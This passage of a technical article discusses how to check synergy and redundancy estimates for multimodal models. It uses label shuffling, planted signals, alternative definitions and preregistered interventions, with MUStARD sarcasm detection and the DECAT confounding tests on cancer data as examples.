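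| Plant a known signal in the real inputs | The estimator finds the right atom and amount | An estimator that mistakes one atom for another |
| Use several definitions | The conclusion stays the same | A conclusion that one definition produced |
| Intervene after writing down a prediction | The predicted change occurs | An explanation that would fit any result |

Shuffling the labels destroys the relation between the inputs and the label, so any nonzero value the method still produces is error. The analyst has to repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including any step that used the labels, such as training BATCH's three classifiers. Someone who tried 81 analyses and reported the one with the most synergy would have to repeat all 81 on each shuffled dataset and again keep the highest synergy. Riedl and Rosas stress this kind of comparison because synergy is calculated by subtracting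 large estimated quantities, and the errors in those estimates accumulate in the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random repetitions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

How labels are shuffled matters when examples come in groups. MUStARD's clips come from several television shows, and the words, voices and faces could each indicate which show a clip is from. If some shows contain more sarcasm than others, this shared information would appear as redundancy. It might explain BATCH's estimates of about 0.15 bits in every input and 0.14 bits of redundancy in every pair. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset removes this pattern along with every other relationship between inputs and labels. Shuffling them only within each show preserves it, so the atoms that remain would indicate how much of the result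 came from recognising the show.

Shuffling one input within each label is a more specific test. The researcher exchanges recordings among the sarcastic clips, and separately among the sincere ones. This preserves each input's relation to the label, and under BROJA those relations alone determine R, U1 and U2. If those estimates change, the estimator is unstable. Synergy can change even if the estimator is stable, because each transcript now has a different recording.

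Synergy doesn't always fall to zero, though. The next table gives its exact value in bits for four cases from earlier sections.

| System | Synergy before | Synergy after |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Two copies with independent errors | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tone cue and garbled transcript cue | 0 | 0.07 |

With XOR, all the synergy depends on the actual pairing. The two noisy copies lose no synergy, because theirs comes from two independent chances to read the same label. The garbled transcript gains synergy, because shuffling makes its errors independent of those in the tone cue. For MUStARD, a clash between words and delivery is a property of a particular clip, so shuffling should remove much of the synergy. If most of the 0.34 bits for video and text remained, a clash would be a poor explanation for them.

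Both kinds of shuffling can show that a method finds too much, but not that it would find a real effect. Planted signals can test this. The ten artificial datasets used this approach but were flawed, partly because nobody had calculated their correct atoms. A better version would keep the 690 real clips and replace only the labels. The researcher could divide the transcripts into two equal groups by some feature that the text classifier can detect, do the same for the videos, and set each label to the XOR of the two groups. If the two groupings are independent, flipping 19 percent of the labels at random would leave about 0.30 bits of synergy, with the other atoms at zero.

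Using the transcript group alone as the label, with 26 percent of labels flipped, would create about 0.17 bits of text-unique information, the same amount as in the human ratings. If BATCH misclassified this information as synergy, there would be a technical explanation for the disagreement with the raters. Subjectivity would become a more credible explanation if BATCH recovered both signals correctly.

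Using several definitions also guards against findings that depend on the choice of definition. Riedl and Rosas recommend adding a second measure from a different family, one that can give a different result. For AND, for example, BROJA and MMI both give a synergy of 0.5 bits, but their agreement is little reassurance because another definition gives 0.311 bits. That definition measures how much a signal could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either input alone. For MUStARD, the finding most likely to change under another definition is that text has almost no unique information.

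Riedl and Rosas also list what a claim about synergy should report, including the choice of sources and target, at least one alternative to each, and results on simple gates with known answers. Reporting these doesn't prevent an analyst from choosing the version that favours a particular explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its own framework has the same limitation, but argues that readers can treat the choice as an assumption once it is reported.

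The most direct way to test an explanation is to predict the result of an intervention before running it. To test whether a model detects sarcasm from a clash between words and tone, researchers could have actors record praise and complaints in both flat and cheerful voices. If the model detects a clash, a flat voice should make it more likely to call praise sarcastic and less likely to call a complaint sarcastic. If it relies on tone alone, a flat voice should have the same effect on both. Writing down the expected direction and size of the effect beforehand allows the result to contradict the explanation. The experiment would show only what the model uses, so a claim about the performance gain would need its own prediction, such as how much a model that lets words and tone interact will outperform an additive one on new clips.

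### Confounding that survives the null tests

A researcher can misinterpret an estimate even when it passes the statistical tests above. Suppose tissue images and gene activity both reveal which type of cancer a patient has, and a particular mutation is more common in some types. Both inputs then help predict the mutation, and a decomposition correctly identifies redundancy. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the mutation leaves visible traces in the tissue, when the images only reveal the cancer type.

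*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) applies DECAT, a set of tests for this problem, to cancer data. For a given modality and prediction task, DECAT classifies the predictive signal as shared with another modality, modality-specific, spurious or absent. It can also return "indeterminate" when the evidence is insufficient. It doesn't calculate PID atoms.

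DECAT compares five measurements with shuffled data. It checks whether matched images and gene profiles have more in common than randomly matched ones, and whether the model's representation of a modality predicts the label better than it predicts shuffled labels. If the model separates shared features from modality-specific ones, DECAT also checks which of them the model uses to make the prediction. Finally, it checks whether the signal is stable across groups of patients, and counts an unstable signal as spurious even if it appears in both modalities.

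Steiner and colleagues first tested DECAT on artificial data with known answers, using 2,555 trained representations. It correctly identified the absence of a signal in 94 to 97 percent of cases. Its other results depended heavily on the model. Some models, such as CLIP, produce a single representation for each modality without separating shared from modality-specific information. With these, DECAT identified shared signals 95 to 98 percent of the time but never identified modality-specific ones, which it usually classified as shared.

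This error became more common with more data when the model was canonical correlation analysis, a standard method for finding what two datasets have in common. False claims of shared signal rose from almost none with 50 evaluation samples to 22 percent with 1,000. With models that do separate the two kinds of information, false claims stayed near zero, mainly because DECAT returned "indeterminate" more often.

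The researchers then used data from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. CLIP and canonical correlation analysis led to a false claim of a shared signal in 83 to 84 percent of the cases that had none. An explanation can therefore be wrong even when the dataset is large and the modalities match convincingly.

DECAT also flagged predictions that looked good by ordinary measures. One task was to predict from tissue images whether a tumour had an above-average number of mutations. The AUC was 0.24 lower when the researchers compared patients only with others who had the same type of cancer, so much of the apparent success came from telling cancer types apart. DECAT flagged this problem without being given the cancer types. Across 16 genes and five image models, the predictions it flagged more often also tended to lose more accuracy in the same comparison, with rank correlations between 0.81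 and 0.94.

The way Steiner and colleagues selected patients may weaken this evidence. To make instability visible, they built one group partly from patients with extreme values of the label or of the model's score, which could shift the group along a genuine predictive signal as well as a spurious one. A label that images predict equally well within every cancer type would be a useful control, because DECAT should not flag it.

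Steiner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. DECAT detects confounding only if the patient groups differ in the relevant way. When they did not, its detection rate on artificial data fell to between 4 and 5 percent. It also found only 5 to 20 percent of spurious signals that worked through a proxy, a feature that accompanies the real cause. A verdict of "shared" means only that the signal is stable and appears in both modalities, not that the same biological process produced it. DECAT has no category for synergy, so it could help test a claim that two inputs overlap, but not the claim that sarcasm lies in the conflict between them.
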